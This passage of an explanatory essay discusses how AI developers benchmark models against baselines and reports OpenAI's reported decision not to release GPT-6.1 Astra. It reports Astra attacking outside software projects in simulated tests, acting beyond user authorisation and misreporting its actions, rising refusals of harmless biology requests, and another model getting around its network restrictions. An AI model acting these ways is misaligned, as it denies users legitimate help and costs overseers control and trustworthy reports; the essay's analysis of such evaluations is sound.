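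SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested both models with safeguards, and its results complicate the overview's claims. Refusals of dangerous biology requests rose from 66.2% to 82.9%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 1% to 4.7%. That 3.7-point increase would fail a 2-point margin. d′, which measures how well a model separates the two kinds of request, fell from 2.74 to 2.63, so the gain in safety may reflect greater caution rather than better judgement. In OpenAI's own biology test, however, d′ rises if every safe answer to a severe request counts as a refusal.

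The overview also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found such attacks more likely with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so its behaviour on a real network may differ. Even so, the institute's result conflicts with OpenAI's own tests of scope.

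Published figures can also change after release. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had run the tests with the wrong configuration. It also updated several alignment tests. On the updated test of how often a model tries to get around a blocked action, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 5% to 7.3%. A developer who compared a new model's score on that test with the old 5% would be using the wrong baseline.

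Anthropic's system cards show that the choice of baseline can change the verdict on a model. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 assesses user wellbeing, honesty, safety when using tools, and alignment. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Fable 5, a more capable model already in general use. The Opus 5 card reports no new concerning alignment properties.

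Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes the alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic released it anyway. An absolute limit on risk would allow the release, but a non-inferiority test against the previous Sonnet might not. With only an absolute limit, risk could rise with each release until it reached that limit, so a developer may want both.

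### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI reportedly applied the principle it had announced after the GPT-4o update. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company dropped a planned October launch after internal tests showed that the model acted beyond what users had authorised and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication.

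Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one for authorised scope and one for reporting its actions. According to Mint, it had improved on "laziness", or putting in less effort when a task gets hard. A model that persists longer may complete more tasks but also be more likely to continue without permission. If OpenAI had added up the gains and losses, the improved persistence could have offset the two failures. Jain's description suggests that those failures were enough to stop the release.

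The details come from press reports. Jain's comments come from a Wall Street Journal interview that other outlets repeated, while Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, credits the New York Times. The test results may not have been the only reason for the decision, which came at a time of public pressure to slow AI development. Days earlier, OpenAI had paused much of the work on its most capable models after another model got around its network restrictions during training.

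The reported reasons match OpenAI's promise that problems with deception or reliability could block a launch. They don't show how OpenAI would treat a model whose only fault was flattery. The reports also omit the two scores and the threshold for passing, so we can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was clearly unacceptable or the tests were too small to show that it was safe enough.
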